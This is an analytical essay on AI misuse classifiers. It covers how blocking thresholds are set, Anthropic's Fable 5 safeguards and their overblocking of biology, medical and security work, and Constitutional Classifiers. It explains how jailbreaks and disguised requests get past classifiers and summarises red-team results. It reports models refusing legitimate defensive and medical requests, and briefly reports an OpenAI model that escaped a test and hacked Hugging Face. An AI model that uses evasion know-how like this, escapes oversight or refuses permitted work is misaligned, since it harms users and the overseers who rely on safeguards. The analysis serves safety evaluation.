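Instead of using the formula, engineers can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Course slides by SLDS LMU, a statistical learning group at the University of Munich, apply both methods to a set of loan applications. With one common type of classifier, the best threshold on the data was far from the theoretical one. A bank can test thresholds this way because it has records of past defaults, but an AI developer presumably has very few confirmed attempts to build a biological weapon to test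 on.

To check directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million allowed requests are harmful, a developer would have to examine about 3 million of them and find no harmful ones. The reviewers would also have to be almost perfect, because if they wrongly marked one harmless request in 10,000 as harmful, they would report about 300 harmful requests in a sample that contained none.

Poor calibration can be a reason to block more. Suppose the developer's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. When the estimate is 1 in 5,000, the true probability is either 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 500, and the average of the two is slightly more than 1 in 1,000. A developer with a threshold of 0.1% should therefore block a request it estimates to have only a 0.02% chance of being harmful. However, this means that legitimate users have more requests blocked because the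 developer is uncertain about its own classifier.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reasoned similarly, though without a formula, when it explained its release of Fable 5. In its launch announcement of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means large-scale attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. At launch, requests flagged in any of these areas went to Claude Opus 4.8.

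Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy. Models of Fable's class beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

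Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure could be this low even if the safeguards blocked almost all biology requests, because most people use the model for something else. It also counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But it does support one part of the company's case, that the great majority of sessions had the full model throughout.

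Anthropic also wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Biologists would have been left with a weaker model either way, but the broad block let everyone else use the new model sooner. The company could then refine the classifier while the model was in use, and it released a narrower classifier in August.

This comparison justifies releasing the model with a broad block instead of not releasing it, but it gives less support for making the block so broad. A somewhat narrower classifier would have given programmers and accountants the same early access and served some biologists as well, so the blocked biologist's loss counts in full when measured against that alternative. Elkan warned that people easily measure different missed opportunities from different baselines and end up with contradictory estimates of loss.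 A developer could make that mistake by using the comparison with delay to treat wrongful blocks as no loss at all.

### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic drew finer distinctions in cybersecurity than in biology. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in June, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
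|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
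| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The prohibited activities are much more useful to attackers than to defenders, though some have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because it has a high potential for harm and is common in real attacks.

Anthropic's policy on software flaws follows the idea that C_miss is only the harm added by the model's help. If many widely available models can find a flaw, a criminal gains little from Fable's help and a defender gains the chance to fix it, so Anthropic prefers to allow the request. It aims to block searches for complex flaws that other available models would not find. It also blocks the automatic writing of exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Which searches are blocked therefore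 depends partly on what other companies' models can do, so a search that counts as high-risk this year may be low-risk next year.

The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Anthropic doesn't consider low-risk requests very worrying in themselves, but a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. According to Anthropic, the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any previous launch.

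Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1, released in September, citing the model's greater hacking ability. The new safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A miss does more harm when the model is more capable, so under the cost rule the developer should lower the threshold. A better classifier doesn't change that threshold, but it can score more harmless requests below it.

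### A margin against jailbreaks

Anthropic's second argument for a wide margin concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and make the system answer only a few requests it would otherwise have blocked. If the threshold lies at the edge of the dangerous region, even a narrow jailbreak can get a dangerous request answered, whereas with a wide margin the few extra requests it gets answered are probably benign.

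Suppose that requests lie on a scale of danger from 0 to 100, that serious harm begins at 70, and that a jailbreak lets an attacker reach 20 points beyond the classifier's blocking threshold. With the threshold at 70, the attacker can get answers to requests as high as 90. With the threshold at 40, the same jailbreak reaches only 60, so the attacker gains only help that the developer had blocked as a precaution.

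Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. At the end of June 2026 it judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. If that judgement is right, the margin was working as intended. The cost rule alone does not capture this benefit, because it assigns each request a fixed probability of harm and does not account for people who are trying to change the score.

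The argument works only if a jailbreak makes a harmful request look somewhat safer, but a disguise can make it look completely safe. The attackers who made a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", for example, were trying to make a dangerous answer look like a recipe. A disguise that fully succeeds gets past the classifier however wide the margin is, and so does a universal jailbreak. A wide margin therefore protects well against clumsy or partial attacks and much less against the best ones, and it blocks the same legitimate requests in either case.

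### The pause of November 2026

By late 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down enough to manage the risks, though he called stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

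Press reports partly merged this release pause with another decision in the same essay, to delay training Anthropic's next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause depends on the classifiers, and the sentence announcing it gives neither an end date nor an error rate that they must reach.

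The pause covers the general release of new models. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier, on 9 November. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allowed it to offer that model to all users.

In June, Anthropic preferred a broad block to a delay, but in November it accepted a delay. It is unclear from Amodei's sentence whether the classifiers were missing too much harm or blocking too many legitimate users. But a developer can always reduce misses by lowering the threshold, so the pause suggests that Anthropic found no setting that was both safe enough for the new models and permissive enough to make releasing them worthwhile.

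## The case that overblocking costs more than developers count

To derive a sensible threshold from the harm that errors cause, a developer must know how much harm a wrongful block does. Critics of overblocking argue that developers underestimate this harm.

Some critics object on principle. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, wrote on X that filters so sensitive that they often block medical questions are "deeply wrong" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He added that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

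An anonymous biologist made a longer case in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argued that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strong regulation of a new technology must first show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The biologist said Anthropic had not shown this, and that outsiders could not check its tests of biological risk because it had not published their contents. The biologist also argued that AI models might save millions of lives through medicine.

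The same post argues that smarter models can speed up biology only to a limited extent, because researchers still have to run slow experiments. If experiments limit what both drug developers and weapon makers can gain from Fable, a wrongful block does less harm than critics fear, and a missed dangerous request also does less harm. The threshold for blocking depends on the ratio of these two harms, which may hardly change.

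### Complaints from the first days

The day after the launch, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from named users. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. One of those sessions contained only the word "hello!", and Famulare said the model had not yet read any files. The cause is unclear. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for an application security job. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote on X that Fable treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

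A journalist tried to reproduce such complaints for Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) by asking simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads online. The system switched to Opus 4.8 and announced the change before answering.

Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used genomics program that measures gene activity, and wanted Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes spending some time on a detailed plan with instructions for testing. The system flagged the plan at once, although the task was software engineering, and offered to send it to Opus 4.8 instead.

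Anthropic conceded part of the criticism when a spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards were too stringent. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Silicon Canals reported.

The classifier made obvious mistakes in these cases, but we can't tell from them how often it makes them. Claburn cited an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If one user in a thousand had a bad experience, that would be 18,000 to 30,000 people, enough to produce many complaints on social media. People who use a model all day run into more blocks than occasional users and probably post about them more, so complaints over-represent heavy users. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this bias.

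### Evaluators who could not test the model

Independent testers encountered the same blocks and, unlike most users, counted them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes several organisations' attempts to evaluate Fable 5 before its suspension in June. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, found that about 8% of its tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, about 35% fell back, some of them partway through. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

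Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one with Opus answering the refused questions and one with every refusal marked as a failure. Marking refusals as failures barely changed Fable's score on the company's overall index, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th.

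The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's rule of keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Anthropic's safeguards caused this problem, but a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

With the classifiers switched on, testers can still measure what a customer receives, but they have more trouble measuring what the underlying model can do, which a government or safety researcher may need to know. Their scores can also go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

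### How an average hides the people it blocks

Anthropic's launch figure, that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, could be true even if biologists lost the full model in most of their sessions. Suppose that 2% of sessions are about biology, and that the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would flag 18 of the 20 biology sessions and about 10 of the other 980, for an overall rate of about 2.8%.

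The numbers in that example are invented, but a small test found a similar contrast. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report from June 2026, describes testing Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, with 15 questions in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

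Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true block rate for such questions were below about 80%. The probe's overall rate of 36% is much less informative because it depends on which subjects the author chose. More philosophy questions and fewer biology questions would have lowered it.

A larger study found the same unevenness within medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and three other models eight sets of biomedical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble the American medical licensing exam. On RareBench, which tests diagnosis of rare diseases from lists of symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The other three models refused none of the RareBench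 cases and at most 0.4% of the questions in the other text-only sets.

On MedQA, 92% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, so the classifier mostly blocked questions about mechanisms that medical students learn before they treat patients. Difficulty was not the reason, since 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable refused or got wrong were answered correctly by all three other models.

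Blocking on this scale was unusual. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology questions, tested 52 leading models, and most answered the large majority of the harmless questions.

An average can also hide who benefits when a classifier improves. In August, Anthropic reported that its new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which in the invented example would reduce the flagged share of biology sessions from 90% to 13.5%. But Anthropic still diverted virology, toxicology and molecular design, and wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If professionals account for a tenth of the biology sessions and the classifier still flags all of theirs, the flagged share for students and patients would be only about 4%, while professionals, who have the most to gain from the stronger model, would have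 seen no change.

### Costs that leave no record

A developer can see from its logs that a request was blocked, but not what the user did next. Some users rephrase the question or accept the weaker model's answer. Others give up on the task, stop asking about the subject or take their work to a model with fewer safeguards. A drop in biology questions after a launch with a strict classifier could mean that biologists have left or that they were never very interested.

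When blocked users leave, the developer's figures improve. Suppose half the biology sessions in the earlier example disappear because biologists have stopped using the model. The classifier then flags about 19 of the remaining 990 sessions, and the overall rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%. A developer that watched only this rate would mistake the loss of biologists for an improvement in the classifier, which has not changed.

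A block can also disrupt more than the request it stops. According to the 120-question probe, when one copy of the model directs several others, a single error can halt the whole job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through a task. If a classifier had an independent 1% chance of blocking each step of a 50-step job, it would interrupt about 40% of such jobs.

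Some legitimate users also pay for requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before the model has written anything, a policy it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. The company explains the difference by saying that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates were lowest in the categories where it charges.

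Nobody has published a measurement of how many people leave or stop asking after a classifier wrongly blocks them. A developer could estimate this by comparing how often users return after a probable false positive with how often similar users return after an ordinary answer. Until someone does, the claims that the effect is large and that it is small are both plausible but untested.

### How much a fallback saves

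Defenders of strict classifiers reply that a flagged user still gets an answer from a good model. The study by Okonkwo and colleagues allows a rough check. They used Anthropic's API without turning on fallback, so refused questions went unanswered and they could count them separately. They also tested Opus 4.8 on the same questions. If Opus does as well on the questions Fable refused as it does on the whole set, the combined score for Fable with Opus as its fallback is easy to estimate.

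| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback (estimate) | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 17.4% | 79.7% | about 96% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | about 80% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 12.4% | 57.7% | about 64% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (first diagnosis correct) | 99.4% | 0.4% | about 28% | 27.4% |

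In the first three rows, fallback recovers most of what users lose to refusals. A medical student who falls back to Opus loses almost nothing, because Opus already passes the exam easily. On RareBench, fallback gives the user an answer instead of a refusal, but the user gains nothing from the stronger model.

It is hard to know how much better Fable would have done on the rare diseases. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt, Fable answered 104 of them, and its first diagnosis was correct in 39%. The other models scored 21% to 28% on the full set. But the 104 cases may have been easier than the rest, so Fable's true advantage could be smaller.

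Agents' Last Exam reports a similar result for longer tasks. Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus, although the two groups contained different tasks. Opus alone passed 15.8%.

Fallback therefore keeps most of the value on routine questions and less on hard ones, where people have the most reason to want the stronger model. It also works only if the weaker model answers, and API customers have to turn it on themselves.

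Anthropic's other reply, that an early release with broad blocks was better than a delay, is fairly convincing in Patro's case. Patro had already moved several programs to the new language with versions of Opus, and eventually finished the rewrite of salmon despite the block. But someone who spends an afternoon preparing a request for Fable that gets blocked, or whose job stops halfway, can end up worse off than if the new model had never appeared.

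### When a false positive weakens a defence

Critics also argue that overblocking can make the world less safe. If a classifier blocks the people who stop attacks from using the model, some attacks may succeed that would otherwise have failed.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, so switching from one to the other would not have helped. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with publicly released weights, on the company's own machines,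 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can’t have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". The attacking system was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026), a prominent supporter of open models, argued that a closed model had caused damage that an open model helped repair.

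Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommended that defenders have a model of their own ready before an attack. The company has a commercial interest in open models, and it did not report how much time it lost to the blocks. The incident shows that a classifier can obstruct defenders during an attack, but not how often this happens. A hospital or a small firm might not have had a spare model or the machines to run it.

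*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people defend computer systems. The study used 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all the prompts, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker finds them. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them. They also refused more often when students wrote that they had authorisation.

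These figures apply only indirectly to safety classifiers. The researchers searched the text of each response for signs of refusal, so they mostly measured what the models themselves had learned to refuse. They also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, and the three models date from 2024. The refusal rates don't measure whether any team lost a server because a model refused to help.

To judge whether blocking makes computer systems safer overall, a developer would have to count both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 security requests, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. Blocking them all reduces total harm only if blocking an attacker's request prevents, on average, more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a defender's request causes. That could well be true for requests to write an exploit against a power grid and false for requests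 to explain a suspicious log file. The balance also depends on how easily each group can switch to another model. Attackers can freely use models without safeguards, while a company's security staff may have to use the products their employer has approved.

Anthropic has since given defenders some of this help back. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

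The argument is harder to test in biology. Researchers who develop vaccines and treatments also protect people against engineered diseases, and for most of 2026 they could not use Fable for their main work without special access. Okonkwo and colleagues measured the refusals, but nobody has measured whether those refusals delayed a vaccine or led to a missed diagnosis. Any such harm would emerge over years and be hard to trace to a classifier, just as it is hard to show that a classifier prevented an attack.

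## The case that better classifiers shrink the trade-off

The arguments for strict and for lenient classifiers are about where to set the threshold on an existing classifier. A third position is that developers should improve the classifier itself, because a more accurate one can block fewer legitimate users and miss less harm at the same time. In the bell-curve example, at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the weaker classifier missed 61% of harmful requests and the stronger one missed 24%.

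A drop in blocked requests can also come from a higher threshold or narrower rules. To tell whether the classifier became more accurate, an outsider needs the miss rate too, measured under the same rules before and after the change.

### Training data from written rules

A language model wrote the training examples for the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 from the constitution, a plain-language list of rules. Anthropic also translated the examples into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden subject in an unfamiliar form. Training from written rules makes the classifiers fairly easy to change. A developer can forbid something new, or permit something it used to forbid, by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining.

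To test the classifiers, the team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without protection. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone. The test included many attacks the team already knew about, and the training data had imitated known jailbreaks, so the results probably overstated how well the classifiers work somewhat.

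Human attackers were harder to stop. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration made the attackers' work easier because they got immediate feedback from a grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have responded to each new attack.

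The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### What the 0.38% figure measured

The 0.38% figure for the 2025 classifiers is an increase in refusals, but Anthropic treats both it and the later system's 0.05% as totals when it calculates an 87% drop between them.

A request that both the model and the classifier would refuse adds to the share of traffic that the classifier flags, but not to the increase in refusals. The older classifiers therefore probably flagged at least 0.38% of traffic, and on this count the 87% figure is, if anything, too low. That figure is also very uncertain, because it rests on 19 extra refusals that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

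The scope of the rules makes a bigger difference. The 2025 classifiers refused 1.74% of traffic when their rules, like the later system's, covered more than chemical weapons, so that rate is the fairer starting point. Refusals fell about 35-fold from that rate, which supports the engineering position better than the figure Anthropic published. The comparison is still rough because the two teams chose their thresholds differently and measured them on different traffic.

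### Reading the answer beside the question

Cunningham and colleagues first improved the system by using a single classifier, which they call an exchange classifier, to read each answer together with its prompt. They used their standard prompt classifier with no special training for this task, so the gain came from the extra information.

They then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps, and paid testers to attack each version by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The last column of the table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the oldest design, which is set to 1, calculated from the savings the researchers reported.

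| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | about 1.5 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | about 0.28 |
| Cascade with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | under 0.04 |

The researchers tuned the systems to similar refusal rates on harmless chat, so the fall in vulnerabilities is evidence of better classifiers and not just stricter ones. The counts are small, though. If the exchange classifier were no more robust than the oldest design, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found across the two systems about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would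 produce a result at least that favourable only about 4% of the time. But this calculation treats every query as equally serious, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties between some rounds.

A better classifier can also force attackers to disguise their requests more heavily, which tends to make the answers that still get through less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They took the gap between the two results as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that weaken the model's answers less.

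### A cheap first look

The exchange classifier was robust but used a lot of compute, because it ran a fairly large model on every exchange. The cascade avoids most of that compute by running a smaller classifier on all the traffic and passing about 10% of it to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse.

The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit, the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.1 because it reads only a tenth of them. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the 0.43-unit total. Newer underlying models and other engineering changes reduced the total further, to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier uses.

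A false alarm at the first stage of the cascade leads only to a second check, so the developer can set that stage's threshold very low. If the first stage sends 10% of traffic to the second, and the second refuses one in 200 of those exchanges, the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic. But a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection.

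For the final system they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model works out its next token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

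The probe screens every exchange, and suspicious ones go to a second stage that combines its score with that of a separate classifier. Combining them helps because they appear to make different mistakes. Let each of two classifiers separate harmful from legitimate requests by *d* standard deviations, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Averaging their scores keeps the two groups the same distance apart but narrows the spread within each, so the separation becomes

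*d* × √(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

If the errors are identical, *ρ* is 1 and the average is no better than either score. In the bell-curve example, the weaker classifier had a separation of 3, and it missed 61% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Averaging two such classifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises the separation to about 3.5 and lowers the miss rate to 43% at the same false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, the separation rises to about 4.2 and the miss rate falls to 17%. A developer can therefore improve its system by adding a classifier that is no better than the one it has, if the new one fails on different requests.

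The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, which is the 40-fold saving reported in the paper's abstract. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older design, so the saving over the older design is closer to 27-fold. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system on an earlier model.

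Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations without acting on the scores. This gives a good estimate of how often the system would step in on ordinary traffic, but it cannot show how people would react to being stopped. For example, a chemist might rephrase a blocked question five times and set off the classifier each time.

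In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found an attack that made the final system give all eight answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Bounty testers had also failed to find such an attack on the cascade without probes, but experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. When paid testers find no such attack, this suggests that attackers of similar skill and persistence would also struggle, but it is much weaker evidence about a well-funded team.

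### The August 2026 biology update

In August 2026 Anthropic used the constitution to correct the very broad biology classifier it had launched with Fable 5. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Patients could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms or lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

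Anthropic attributes the change partly to the classifier becoming better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. But its diagram of the update also shows the boundary between allowed and blocked content moving towards the dangerous end, which narrows the safety margin. The 85% figure combines both effects.

Loosening such a strict classifier at first frees many legitimate requests for a small rise in misses. In the bell-curve example, the weaker classifier can block 90% of legitimate biology requests and miss only about one harmful request in 100,000. If the developer raises the threshold until it blocks 13.5% of legitimate requests, those blocks fall by 85% and misses rise to 2.9% of harmful requests, even though the classifier is no more accurate than before. Whether 2.9% is tolerable depends on how much harm each miss does, and for requests about pandemic pathogens it might well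 not be.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. The update clearly helped ordinary users. Readers can't tell from the announcement how much of that help came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

### The September 2026 cybersecurity update

Fable 5.1 brought a similar reduction for computer security on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the release partly as a response to customer feedback about safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, while MacRumors (2026) reported about 60% fewer false positives for users of Claude Code. These are different claims because an intervention can be correct,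 so a classifier that stopped catching criminals would also intervene less often.

Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. This figure probably reflects the August improvement rather than a further cut, since the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes that model's biological safeguards as the same ones Anthropic deployed with Fable 5.

The same release changed the cybersecurity rules. Anthropic began to let all Fable users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but continued to block searches in compiled programs, the form that computers run. The new rule helps defenders more, because they usually have the source code of the software they protect, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version. Any fall in blocks on source-code searches results from this change of policy, and could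 happen even if the classifier made no mistakes before or after it.

Much of a large drop in blocked requests can come from a change in policy. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 security requests, of which 40 are searches for flaws in source code that the rules prohibit, 50 are permitted requests blocked by mistake and 10 are real attacks. If new rules permit the 40 searches and a better classifier avoids 20 of the mistakes, 40 blocks remain. Total blocks have fallen by 60%, but the original mistakes have fallen by only 40%, from 50 to 30.

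Anthropic published a more telling comparison for work that its rules had always meant to allow, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. The company sampled security-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

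The classifier blocked less even with a wider safety margin, which on its own should have increased blocks. This suggests that the classifier had become more accurate. However, the comparison does not fully separate accuracy from policy, because Anthropic attributes part of the drop to its revised policy. Finding a flaw in source code looks much like fixing one, so a classifier that no longer has to block the search for flaws can probably allow repairs more easily.

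The classifier follows the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its automated testers to the training data. It also gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because such tasks would make widespread abuse possible.

### Evidence on misses

Customers complain about wrongful blocks but cannot see missed attacks. A developer under pressure from customers therefore has more reason to advertise fewer blocks than to publish its miss rate. Anthropic did publish several tests of what gets past the classifiers for Fable 5.1.

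One test measured the share of harmful security requests that the classifiers flagged. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" it, meaning that the test is no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best classifiers. This result rules out a large loosening, but not a small one. A classifier that catches all 300 examples in a test could still miss up to 1% of similar requests, and a larger share of requests that a determined attacker has disguised.

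Another test used an automated attacker, a language model without safety training that tried to get Fable to carry out tasks such as building ransomware in an isolated environment. The attacker could make up to 400 calls, see when the safeguards blocked it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran the same attacker against both versions and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, even though Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive work. This is the best evidence in the September update for the engineering position.

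Results over a longer period are harder to compare. When Fable 5 launched in June, the security news site SC Media reported that automated attacks succeeded against it 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since removed two tasks from its automated test, added seven and upgraded the grader, so the June figure cannot be compared directly with Fable 5.1's results.

Outside testers also had little success. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known flaws and never got a complete one from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one consisted of finding and repairing a vulnerability, which its rules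 now permit, and that the other ten relied on requests that were each defensive or educational, which the rules also permit. In four of those ten sessions, the testers did get a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

A change of policy can lower both error rates without any change to the classifier. When Anthropic permits vulnerability searches, blocking a defender's search becomes a mistake that the company can correct, and answering an attacker's search no longer counts as a miss. The new rule may be right, but miss rates from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

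The same system card shows how informative a pair of error rates can be when the rules don't change. Anthropic tested its models, without their classifiers, on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It tested each model alone and on Claude.ai, which adds standing safety instructions.

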